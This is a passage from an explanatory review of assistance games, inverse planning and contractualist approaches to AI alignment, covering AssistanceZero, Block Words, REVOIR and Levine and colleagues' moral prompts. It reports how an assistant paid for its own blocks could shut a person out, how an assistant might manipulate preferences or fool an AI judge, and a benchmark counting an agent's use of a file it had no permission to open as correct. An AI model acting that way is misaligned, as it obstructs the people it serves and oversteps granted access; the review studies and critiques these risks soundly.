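AssistanceZero performed just as well when the researchers turned off the search during testing and let the policy head choose every action. The policy head had learned during training to reproduce the search's choices, so searching again added little. The search was also shorter in testing, with 20 simulations per move instead of 100, and the simulated person was the one the assistant had trained with. A longer search might have helped more with an unfamiliar person or building.

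Running without the search is faster, but it weakens the argument that the system is safe because it estimates what the person wants and acts cautiously when unsure. Without the search, no step multiplies a goal's probability, such as 60%, by a reward and compares the result with waiting. The assistant may still wait in the right places, but only because the policy head learned to during training. An inspector could no longer trace an action to a goal estimate, and correcting the goal head's output would not change what the assistant does.

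The assistance game still matters for such a system because it determined what the policy head learned, but this gives little assurance about situations that training did not cover. Developers could restore some of the explicit structure with little extra computation by keeping the goal head running and blocking any action whose expected reward it estimates to be negative. That check would catch cases where the policy head departs from the goal head, but not cases where the goal head is wrong.

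### Eight models of a builder

AssistanceZero needs millions of steps of practice, far more than real people could provide, so it trains with a model of a person. The theory allows many kinds of model. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games that also works when the person is not perfectly rational. But designers still have to supply the model of the person's behavior.

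Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of how people build. Two of them, trained with PPO and AlphaZero, learned to maximise reward by building known houses. Three learned to imitate people from recordings: one from people building alone, one from people building with a human assistant, and one from both. The other three used a method called piKL, which combined each imitation model with a tree search that knows the blueprint. The table shows the two reward-based models and the imitation and piKL models that used all the recordings. Lower prediction error is better.

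| Model of the person | Error in predicting people's actions | House built after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. A reward function specifies which house to build, but it barely distinguishes one efficient building order from another, and it leaves out hesitation and mistakes. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated until it reached situations that the recordings didn't cover, and it built too slowly.

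Adding planning kept the imitation model progressing towards a finished house. The researchers adjusted how closely the combined model followed the imitation network until its speed matched people's. They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the combined models did best overall, and those trained with the reward-based models did worst.

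All the recordings came from 18 sessions with five people. The 16 later participants found the assistant useful, so the model was good enough for this task. Someone who builds in an unusual way could still lead the assistant to infer the wrong house. More planning would not help, because the planner would adapt more precisely to the model's inaccurate predictions of what that person will do. The modeled person also plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so they don't deliberately teach it, unlike the person in the office-supplies example.

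### A person with no way to correct the robot

A wrong model of the person can cause worse problems than clumsy help. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already in place. For shape A, the only good next move is to put a block at the side, while for shape B, the side and the top are equally good.

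The robot assumes that the person builds as if alone and chooses at random between equally good moves. It starts with probability *b* that the person wants A. If the person puts a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(A) = *b* / (*b* + ½(1 − *b*)) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

With *b* = 0.3, this is only 46%, so the robot places the last block for shape B. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the goal is B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for B is above two-thirds, a person who wants A has no move that will lead the robot to build it. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect choices.

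This error is misspecification, since no learned judge is involved. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac correct it by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves to be informative. The robot then expects someone who wants B to put the block on top, which rules out A, so it concludes that a block at the side means A. The person can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first.

The remedy assumes that the person chooses moves with the robot in mind. Someone who wants B and puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot will get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot is still easier to control, because its behaviour depends more on what the person does. That seems right for two shapes and one move that settles which is wanted, but their proof covers only games in which a single action can identify the goal.

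Long-term cooperation is harder to guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for repeated games. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee requires both the assistant and the person to follow prescribed learning algorithms, which few people would do.

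### Paying the assistant for its own blocks

Designers can also make mistakes in the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded some versions of PPO only for the assistant's own blocks, to get it to build anything. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

Suppose ten blocks remain and the person is about to place them. If the assistant and the person share a reward, the assistant gains nothing by blocking the doorway and placing the blocks itself, because the pair earns 10 points either way. If the assistant receives points only for the blocks it places, doing this raises its reward from 0 to 10.

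The usual measurements might not reveal the problem, because an assistant that shut the person out would build a larger share of the house and the person would take fewer actions, both of which would look like improvements. In the experiment, the change slightly increased the assistant's share, and the best PPO variant used it. Participants' ratings could expose such behaviour, but designers would need to look for it before giving the assistant to people whose work it might obstruct.

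### Does the assistant have a reason to manipulate?

Armstrong raised a more general objection in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). He argued that these games leave the model of human rationality underspecified, which was also the problem with the canteen customer. An agent whose goal depends on what it learns might therefore push people towards confirming a goal that is easy to achieve. Even if it didn't manipulate people, it might settle on a terrible model of them. Armstrong concluded that learning alone would not be enough.

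In the comments, Christiano and another alignment researcher, Jessica Taylor, disputed the claim about manipulation, pointing out that these games treat the person's values as fixed before the assistant acts. Taylor gave the example of an assistant that assigns a 40% probability to someone liking heroin. A dose is worth +5 if the person likes it and −5 if not, so giving one has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The assistant expects people to report their preferences correctly 80% of the time, and it expects to learn just as much without giving a dose, so it has no reason to give one.

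The reply is convincing about motives, but an assistant that doesn't want to manipulate someone can still misread them. Suppose the person somehow receives a dose, becomes addicted and says they like it. With the same figures, the probability that they always liked heroin rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 73%, and another dose now has an expected value of about +2.3. The mistake is to assume that reports are equally reliable before and after the drug. Christiano agreed that specifying how behaviour relates to preferences is very difficult.

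AssistanceZero avoids the problem of changing preferences because the blueprint fixes the person's goal before the game begins, and nothing the assistant builds can change it. A real person who sees an unplanned balcony may decide to keep it, and a designer then has to judge whether the assistant discovered a preference or created one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change between rounds, but only in a sequence fixed in advance. They prove that learning to assist has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier interactions.

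### Assistance games for language models

An early workshop paper, *Assistance with large language models*, applied the framework to a system that can ask one clarifying question before it answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to longer conversations and household tasks. In its method, REVOIR, a language model proposes several things the user might mean, weights them, and scores possible answers against each. REVOIR then uses an explicit rule to compare the expected value of asking with that of acting.

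Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking the user a question subtracts 0.1. Answering immediately has an expected value of 0.6 and asking first has an expected value of 0.9, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct a wrong answer, which also subtracts 0.1, the expected value of answering first rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so REVOIR answers first.

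On a benchmark of cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples from other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where users could correct answers, REVOIR with the smallest model scored about the same as ordinary prompting (0.56 versus 0.57 out of 1) but had fewer questions and corrections per conversation (2.2 versus 5.1).

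Unlike AssistanceZero without its search, REVOIR still makes the explicit comparison when it decides, so developers can inspect the probabilities and change the penalty for asking a question. Sampling more interpretations might find one that the language model missed, but the comparison cannot correct a wrong weight or score. A language model also graded the answers in the question-answering test, and people agreed with its judgment of quality in only 41 of 57 cases.

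Another option is to train a language model in an assistance game, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggest. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another, which can see the task, would judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would earn nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it could earn reward by fooling the judge, so the usual risk of overoptimisation would remain. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model in a similar way, with a simulated user who knows the hidden intent and a reward based partly on how closely the final answer matches the correct one.

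*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead trains an assistant to maximise the simulated user's average rating over a conversation. This accounts for several turns, but it brings back the incentive to please the rater that assistance games are supposed to remove.

Both methods also depend on how realistic the simulated user is. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may fail with real people, who behave in more varied ways. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by having simulated users give dismissive replies, such as "Just go with your best guess", 20% of the time. REVOIR did not account for such replies but still gave the most accurate answers when users could not correct them. Real users might be unhelpful in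 ways the researchers did not simulate.

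## Block Words: quick guesses checked by an explicit model of behaviour

AssistanceZero acts on its network's prediction of what a person is building, and its planner cannot detect when that prediction is wrong. A system could instead treat quick predictions as candidates and test each one against what the person has done. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) built such a model in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* to explain how people guess one another's goals so quickly. They tested it with Block Words, a game in which someone builds a tower of lettered blocks and an observer tries to guess the word.

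### Inverse planning

Inverse planning infers what someone wants by assuming that they plan sensibly, though not perfectly, to get it. For each possible word, the program simulates how a person who wanted to spell it would act. It then applies Bayes' rule:

*P*(word | actions) ∝ *P*(word) × *P*(actions | word)

*P*(word) is the prior, the word's probability before anyone moves a block. *P*(actions | word) is the likelihood, which is high if the moves make sense for someone spelling that word. Behaviour alone cannot show how rational a person is, so the designers have to write that assumption down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumed that a person chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

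e^(−β*C*(*a*))

where *C*(*a*) is a planner's estimate of the cost of the shortest route to the goal that starts with *a*, and β sets how reliably people pick good moves. They used β = 1. Someone choosing between the start of a four-move route and the start of a six-move route then takes the shorter one 88% of the time.

Checking every word like this is slow, because the blocks in one game could spell between 145 and 807 English words. The researchers therefore used an n-gram model to suggest a few words to check. This type of sequence model predicts the next letter from the previous few, and it learns from how often words appear in ordinary text. They mention neural networks as an alternative but did not test one. The rest of the method would stay the same, as long as the researchers could calculate how likely the network was to make each suggestion.

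### How "pink" drops out

Suppose the person puts *i* on a tower that already reads "nk". The n-gram model completes "ink" to "pink". Then the person puts *t* on top of the *p* block, which is still on the table. "Pink" is still a good guess from the letters alone, but someone spelling "pink" would now have to take the *t* off before moving the *p*, so the move makes little sense for that goal.

The program reaches this conclusion by repeating five steps after every action.

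1. The n-gram model proposes *N* new words, usually completions of the tower the person has just added to.
2. The planner simulates how someone aiming for each new word would have acted from the start.
3. Each new word receives the weight *P*/*Q*. *P* is its prior multiplied by the likelihood of everything the person has done, and *Q* is the probability that the n-gram model would propose it.
4. The program multiplies the weight of each word it kept from earlier by the likelihood of the latest action.
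5. It draws *N* words from the whole collection, favouring those with high weights, and merges any duplicates.

When the *t* lands on the *p*, step 4 lowers the weight of "pink", and step 5 will probably discard it. Statisticians call this kind of procedure sequential Monte Carlo, or a particle filter.

### Correcting a biased proposer

Dividing by *Q*, known as importance weighting, stops a word from gaining probability just because the proposer suggests it often. Suppose there are only two possible goals, with equal priors, and the person's actions have a likelihood of 0.2 under the right goal and 0.02 under the wrong one. Suppose also that the proposer suggests the right goal only 10% of the time.

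| | Right goal | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Prior × likelihood (*P*) | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 |
| Chance of being proposed (*Q*) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight (*P*/*Q*) | 1 | 0.011 |
| Total weight in 1,000 proposals | 100 | 10 |

The right goal gets 100/110 of the weight, or about 91%, the same as Bayes' rule gives without a proposer. It would get 53% if the program weighted each suggestion by *P* alone, and 10% if the program just counted suggestions.

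This correction works only with enough guesses. Two guesses both miss the right goal 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and the program then gives the wrong goal a probability of 100% because it has no other goal to compare it with. With two guesses, the program gives the right goal an average probability of about 19%, far below the correct 91%. It takes 22 guesses to bring the chance of missing the right goal below 10%. The program cannot find a goal that the proposer never suggests, however many guesses are made.

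Missing the right word at first matters less in Block Words than in this example, because the program guesses again after every action and the word becomes more obvious as the tower grows. But the program may still not guess it until late. In one scenario the word was "chump", and the researchers chose moves that made "jump" and "hump" look likely. With two guesses per step, the program mostly failed to propose "chump" until the last move, as did most people. A program that checked every possible word already gave "chump" a substantial probability at the previous pause.

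### People, guesses and exact inference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people in the US and showed each of them 8 of 16 scenarios. The animation paused several times, and participants could enter any number of guesses and delete old ones. They earned less for a correct guess if they had listed more guesses. The researchers compared these guesses with the checked proposals, with exact inference over every word the blocks could spell, and with the n-gram model's unchecked proposals.

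The researchers measured similarity by dividing the overlap between two sets of probabilities by their combined total, so identical sets score 1. Checked proposals scored 0.33–0.36 against people's guesses, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30–0.32 for unchecked proposals. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other. The differences are modest, and the researchers had tuned the proposer to match the same participants' guesses. They also excluded 139 of the 800 responses because participants had added guesses but never removed any. This exclusion may favour a model that prunes its guesses.

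The clearest evidence comes from scenarios like the one with "pink". In another such scenario, the person puts *m* on *f*, which makes "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". People noticed this, and both methods that used inverse planning captured it, but the unchecked proposals did not.

For anyone building an assistant, accuracy and speed matter more than resemblance to people. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true word. The careful planner searches more selectively and replans after every action instead of every second action.

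| Method | Planner | Probability of true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked, 50 guesses | None | 14.6% | 0.003 |
| Exact inference | Quick | 15.3% | 7.3 |
| Checked, 2 guesses | Quick | 17.7% | 0.08 |
| Checked, 50 guesses | Quick | 17.8% | 0.95 |
| Exact inference | Careful | 18.6% | 38 |
| Checked, 20 guesses | Careful | 20.4% | 2.1 |

Checked guessing was about 8 to 90 times as fast as exact inference in these comparisons, and slightly more accurate. The extra accuracy is odd, since the method is supposed to approximate exact inference. The n-gram model may have added information that the explicit model lacked, such as that a half-finished tower is usually the start of the word. If so, the n-gram model was still influencing the answer at 50 guesses. That influence would have helped in this game, but it could make answers worse where the patterns the model has learned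 are misleading.

More guesses made the results more consistent but not much more accurate on average. With the quick planner, the standard deviation between runs fell from 22 percentage points with 2 guesses to 5 points with 50 guesses. This consistency would help an assistant that has to act on a single run.

### Mistakes that more guesses cannot fix

The n-gram model is a heuristic here because its bias only increases the number of guesses needed and, when guesses are few, reduces how many of the possible goals are covered. An error in the prior or in the model of rational action directly changes the answer. If the designers in the two-goal example had given the right goal a prior of 1% instead of 50%, its final probability would be 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0198), or about 9% instead of 91%, even after a million guesses.

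Block Words is a mild example of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took their prior from word frequencies in ordinary text. Even exact inference, which uses no proposer, matched people poorly until the researchers flattened those frequencies to give common words less of an advantage. People apparently expect a wider range of words in a word game than in a newspaper. More planning time also improved accuracy, but adding guesses barely helped.

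If the model of behaviour is wrong, more evidence can make the assistant more confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose the owner of the old letters never opens the drawer because reading them is painful. If the assistant's model assumes that people look at things they treasure, the assistant will treat the unopened drawer as evidence that the owner has forgotten the letters. Suppose each year of neglect doubles the odds of "forgotten". Starting from even odds, after five years the odds are 32 to one, and the assistant is 97% sure that the owner has forgotten them.

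Designers can reduce such errors but probably never remove them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Most algorithms assume something much simpler, such as that people choose the best action with some random noise. It therefore matters whether a small error in that assumption causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, although a more accurate model reduced them. They also cite work showing that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic. In Block Words, for example, an observer who did not know that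 the *p* was glued to the table might rule out "pink" for no good reason.

### What would replace the dictionary?

The program gets the possible goals from a dictionary and the likelihood of each from word frequencies, and a planner can count the moves needed to spell any of them. Human values come with none of this. No list covers everything an owner might want from a study, and a planner can't work out from "respect my mother's memory" which actions would count as success. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested using language models to learn which goals go together in other settings. Researchers have since tried this, but many have also used the language model to check the guesses.

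*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) comes closest to the original division of work. A robot watches someone do a task one to three times, and a model that takes in images and text proposes short programs describing what the person intended, such as putting the utensils in a pot in order of size. A planner then scores each program by how rational the demonstration would have been if that program were correct. The model uses the scores to propose better programs.

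The score has to reward precision, because a vague goal fits almost any behaviour. If someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright, both "put the mug on the coaster" and "put it there without tipping it" fit. If only 5% of the efficient ways to move the mug keep it upright, the demonstration is about 20 times as likely under the second goal, and the planner's score reflects this.

On simulated tasks about arranging objects, the robot succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 22% when the language model judged its own proposals. On tasks that also involved counting or conditions, the figures were 24% and 14%. With a real robot arm and four tasks, they were 57% and 10%. These results are good evidence that the explicit check helps, although the real-robot test was small. The method does not divide by the probability of each proposal, so it lacks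 the guarantee in the two-goal example, and intentions that the language model rarely proposes may still get too little weight.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) also keeps the check explicit but drops the assumption of rationality. A language model writes programs that predict a person's next action, and each program gains weight when its predictions are right and loses weight when they are wrong. Each program gives its predicted action probability 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions. With ε = 0.1 and five possible actions, the observed action has likelihood 0.9 under a program that predicted it and 0.025 under one that didn't. This method doesn't rely on a theory of rational planning that could be wrong, and it can capture habits that no planner would predict. But a program can correctly predict that someone will leave a drawer shut without representing what they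 want, so it is less useful for deciding what to do with the letters.

### Language models that do the checking

Other systems have a language model estimate the likelihood as well. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o proposes what a person might believe or want, then estimates how probable the person's actions would be in each case. An explicit program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. Across five benchmarks of questions about people's thoughts and goals, this raised accuracy from 63% for GPT-4o alone to 81%. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) reports a similar benefit in a test about choosing restaurants. Its method assigned a probability of 37% to a person's true preferences, compared with 5% when the language model answered directly.

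Breaking the question into parts clearly helps, but the answer now depends partly on the language model's likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues report that these estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. Their program also stops searching for further considerations once its confidence in an answer is high enough, so an overconfident likelihood could end the search too early. If the model represents some goal poorly, it may fail to propose that goal and may also underrate it when someone else proposes it.

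In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) took this further by having the language model rate each likelihood on a six-point verbal scale, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". They left out full importance weights because most companies' interfaces do not provide the probabilities needed to calculate them. Average scores improved on most benchmarks. But on a benchmark about a person searching a house, accuracy on questions about the person's goal fell for all four language models, from 40% to 38% for GPT-4o and from 43% to 28% for Llama 3.3. The gains came from questions about what the person believed. Adding step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results on goals. Newer models may estimate likelihoods better, but designers would still need to measure this separately for goals.

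Researchers still use language models for this task. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, then compares its predictions with what the person did. Because the list of candidate goals is fixed, the main risk is that the model makes this comparison incorrectly.

Designers can also have the language model write the explicit model. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) give the language model a description of a situation, such as a maze where each key opens a door of a different colour. The language model writes down the rules, the possible goals and what the person can see, and a standard inverse planner draws conclusions about the person from these. The planner's conclusions matched people's judgments better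 than those the language model drew from the same written rules. The program discards models that fail to run, but a model that leaves out one of the person's goals would still run. Someone reading the list of goals could notice the omission, which is harder to do when the likelihood is computed inside a neural network.

### Training on the check, or asking the person

Running a planner for every guess may be too slow for an assistant that has to keep up with someone. *MindZero* moves the check into training. A language model lists several possible goals with probabilities *q*, and training rewards it with

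Σ *q*ᵢ log(*P*(actions | goalᵢ) *P*(goalᵢ)) − Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

The last term rewards the model for keeping several possibilities open. In the two-goal example, assigning the right goal a probability of 91% earns the highest reward, −2.21. Complete certainty in that goal earns −2.30, and an even split earns −2.76. Training therefore pushes the model towards the answer that Bayes' rule would give. After training, the model answers in one pass with no check. In a simulated household, 12 people finished tasks 20% faster with its help, compared with 3% faster with the same small model before training.

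This makes the likelihood a training target, with the usual risk that the model learns to exploit it. The researchers found that a goal listing every possible household item had a high likelihood because it fit whatever the person picked up. The prior prevents this by giving such goals a low probability. In the household tasks, another language model supplied both the prior and the likelihood, so flaws in its judgment could also affect the guesses.

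An assistant can also check a guess by asking. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a cooking robot that uses a language model to list dishes the person might be making. It asks a question when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum possible for that number of dishes, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. If two dishes have probabilities of 95% and 5%, that share is 29%, so the robot asks only if the penalty is lower than that. An answer can add a new dish to the list, which reweighting the existing dishes cannot do. But the robot measures its uncertainty only over the dishes on its list, so if the person is making something else, that uncertainty may be too low to trigger a question.

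## Resource-rational contractualism: when a quick judgment may replace deliberation

The cooking robot asks a question when it is too unsure which dish someone is making, and otherwise acts on its guess. An assistant whose actions affect several people needs a similar way to decide whether its first moral judgment is good enough. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. In their view, the right action is the one everyone affected would agree to in a fair negotiation with full information and unlimited time. Such negotiations almost never happen, so they argue that an AI system should approximate the result with less demanding methods, and spend more effort when the extra accuracy is worth it.

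### What the parties would agree to

Contractualism is a family of moral theories that ground right and wrong in agreements. Levine and colleagues look for agreements that bring mutual benefit, meaning that each party expects to be better off than without a deal, and that involve no deception, manipulation or coercion. To make this exact, they suggest the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the arrangement *x* with the largest product of gains:

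Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*)

where Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*) is how much person *i* gains compared with having no agreement.

Levine, Chater and colleagues set out the psychological theory behind the proposal in *Resource-rational contractualism*. One of their examples shows why they multiply people's gains instead of adding them. Two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person has no reason to agree. The product is largest when each gets five tokens (5 × 10 = 50), although the total is only $15.

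In this design, a judgment is correct if it matches the outcome of the ideal negotiation, and the quicker methods are heuristics for predicting that outcome. In Block Words, a planner checked each guess against the person's moves. Here, the system usually acts on the quick answer without running a slower method, so a mistake can go unnoticed.

More computing alone would not reach the ideal, because the ideal also assumes perfect information. The simulated negotiation depends on the assistant's estimates of what people want, so an assistant that wrongly believes a neighbour doesn't mind noise will simulate it wrongly, however long the simulation runs. Correcting the estimates takes better data or a conversation with the neighbour.

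### From a stored rule to a real negotiation

Levine and colleagues vary the approximations in two ways. The parties can negotiate in person, the system can simulate them, or it can reuse the result of an earlier negotiation. The negotiation can concern a single case, the weight that each person's welfare should get, or a general rule. Negotiating a single case in person comes closest to the ideal, and applying a stored rule takes the least effort.

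Suppose the household assistant's owner wants to clean the gutters and asks it to take a ladder from the neighbour's garden while the neighbour is at work. On another day, a pipe bursts in the neighbour's house while she is abroad and unreachable, and water is coming through the shared wall. The assistant could break her window and turn off the water.

| Method | Taking the ladder | Breaking the window |
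|---|---|---|
| Rule: leave other people's property alone | No | No |
| Stored weights: count everyone's welfare equally | No, a short delay does little harm | Yes, a window costs less than a flood |
| Precedent: copy the verdict from the most similar case | No | Depends on whether the closest case is a burglary or a rescue |
| Universalisation: imagine everyone doing it | No, people could not rely on finding their ladders | Yes, most people would want their own water turned off |
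| Implied valuation: work out how much the neighbour would think her interests had counted | No, she would feel ignored | Yes, the act protects her house |
| Simulated negotiation | Wait and ask | Yes, and board up the window afterwards |
| Real negotiation | Ask her this evening | Impossible in time |

Levine and colleagues classify training on human feedback as a precedent method, because it presents cases with judgments and has the system give the judgment that fits the closest case. By that description, most chatbots already work near the low-effort end of the range of methods.

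The rule is good enough for the ladder, where every method leads to the same action, but for the burst pipe it forbids something that both households would want. Treating rules as stored agreements lets a system return to the reason for a rule when circumstances change. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 pm. Enforcing the ban protects nobody if all the affected neighbours are invited to a New Year's party and consent to it.

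### Choosing how hard to think

To decide between methods, the system picks the method *m* with the highest value of

E[Δ*u*₁(*x*ₘ) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)]

where *x*ₘ is the arrangement that the method would produce. *C* is the cost of using it, including computing, storage and getting information from people.

Suppose breaking the window gains the owner 3 and the neighbour 20, so the product of their gains is 60. The rule takes no effort and gains nothing, so it is worth 0. A simulated negotiation that takes effort valued at 1 and finds the right answer 90% of the time is worth 0.9 × 60 − 1 = 53. For the ladder, suppose both methods lead the assistant to wait and ask, which gains each household 1. The rule is then worth 1 and the simulation is worth 1 − 1 = 0.

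A designer would have to fix two problems with this formula before using it. First, doubling the scale for one person's gains doubles the product but leaves the cost term unchanged, so an arbitrary choice of units could determine whether the assistant deliberates. Second, two losses multiply to a positive number, so the program must first exclude arrangements that leave someone worse off. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one of several options, and their experiment used written instructions instead.

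### Four prompts and 370 stories

The experiment tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The researchers developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers Hank money to interfere with his neighbour's property. In the easy stories, the stranger offers a tiny reward for serious harm, such as 10 cents for pouring concrete down the drains. In the hard ones, Hank might replace one flower with a plastic one for $1 million. Another 240 stories, half easy and half hard, put an AI agent in a similar position.

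The model was prompted in four ways: to give an immediate verdict, to apply simple rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between rules and negotiation. Under the fourth prompt, it was to simulate a negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise to use a rule.

All the models were nearly perfect on the agents' easy cases. With the rule prompt, they wrote little but did badly on the hard cases. The negotiation prompt brought them close to perfect on those too, but they wrote the most. The prompt that let them choose fell in between on length and accuracy, and it helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. In one hard story, an agent can save a project and $1.2 million in bonuses by retrieving a work email from an unreachable colleague's private archive. DeepSeek R1 refused under the first two prompts and agreed under the other two.

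These results show that a prompt can make a model use its effort more selectively. They are weak evidence that the verdicts are right, because the researchers defined the right answer as the one that brings mutual benefit. They counted breaking the rule as correct in every hard case and keeping it as correct in every easy one. In the negotiation prompt, they also told the models to treat whatever the bargainers agreed to as the moral answer and to ignore prior assumptions about rights.

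In another hard story, a misconfigured folder lets an agent read a file it has no permission to open, and the answer counted as correct is to use the file. Many developers would want the agent to refuse. The prompt tells the model to assume that its decision sets no precedent, but thousands of people may use copies of the same system, and all the copies tend to reason alike. Universalisation seems to suit such a system better than a negotiation about one case.

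### Training a quick judge on slow deliberation

A system can also deliberate in advance and train a faster network on the results. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes a slow "teacher" that gathers arguments from several ethical traditions, rejects any that fall below a universal moral threshold, and weighs the rest. The teacher learns the weights in context and can account for local priorities. A faster model then learns from its conclusions and responds in real time without repeating the whole deliberation.

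Yaacov's example is a care robot whose patient, Mr. Johnson, has severe cognitive impairment, resists essential treatment, and endangers himself and others. Weighing harm, autonomy and empathy leads to a compromise of minimal sedation, gentle guidance without force, and reassurance. A fast model trained on many such cases could respond before anyone got hurt. Nobody has yet built or tested the system.

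Levine and colleagues suggest a related method in which AI debaters bargain on behalf of the people affected and a human committee accepts or rejects each bargain. Developers would then train a model on the accepted bargains.

In both designs, the fast model copies its teacher's mistakes and adds its own, much as AssistanceZero's policy head could when it ran without the search. Average agreement with the teacher can hide the added mistakes. If the fast model matches the teacher in 98% of ordinary cases but only 70% of unusual ones, and one case in 100 is unusual, overall agreement is still 97.7%.

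Yaacov criticises an existing system for relying on weights learned from earlier situations, since deliberation may reveal that the system has misunderstood the current one. The fast model would share this weakness. If Mr. Johnson is resisting because a nurse has brought him someone else's medicine, the learned response would be to calm him down and help the nurse give it to him. The slow part might first try to find out why he is resisting. Yaacov wants the system to deliberate when time permits, but even a robot with plenty of time needs some sign that the case calls for deliberation.

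### Learning when to trust rules

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023), in *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, describe a system that learns from experience how to weigh moral rules against cost-benefit reasoning. They report that a large online experiment confirmed the model's predictions about people. The same team's *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) gives a fuller account, with four experiments and 2,328 participants.

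In one version of the model, each strategy has a value *Q*. After a decision, the learner rates how good or bad it was and updates the strategy that produced it:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(rating − *Q*)

where α is the learning rate. If rules have a value of 20, following one leads to an outcome rated −60, and α is 0.25, their value falls to 20 + 0.25 × (−80) = 0. A second version instead estimates the probability that each strategy will turn out well.

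Participants in the experiments faced 13 dilemmas and read what happened after each choice. In one dilemma, a man frozen with fear blocks the ladder on a sinking ferry, and pushing him off may save the people behind him. The option favoured by cost-benefit reasoning always turned out well for the first group, while following the rule always turned out well for the second. In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 52% to 68% in the first group and fell from 56% to 44% in the second.

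What participants learned also seemed to affect how they allocated real money in the second experiment. They divided £200 between a charity promoting trials that deliberately infect volunteers and one funding conventional medical research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's decision. Those who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the charity promoting infection trials £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 in the other group. A larger repeat found no clear difference across all participants, but did find one among those whose choices suggested they had learned about strategies in general. When rules succeeded, most people seemed to learn a narrower lesson about whether to act or hold back.

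Maier and colleagues are optimistic about this flexibility because people moved towards whatever worked. For an AI system, it is also a risk. The stories changed people's donations to medical charities even though they contained no information about those charities. If an assistant broke small rules during a year of errands and the results were good, it might rely less on rules when it reached the drawer of letters.

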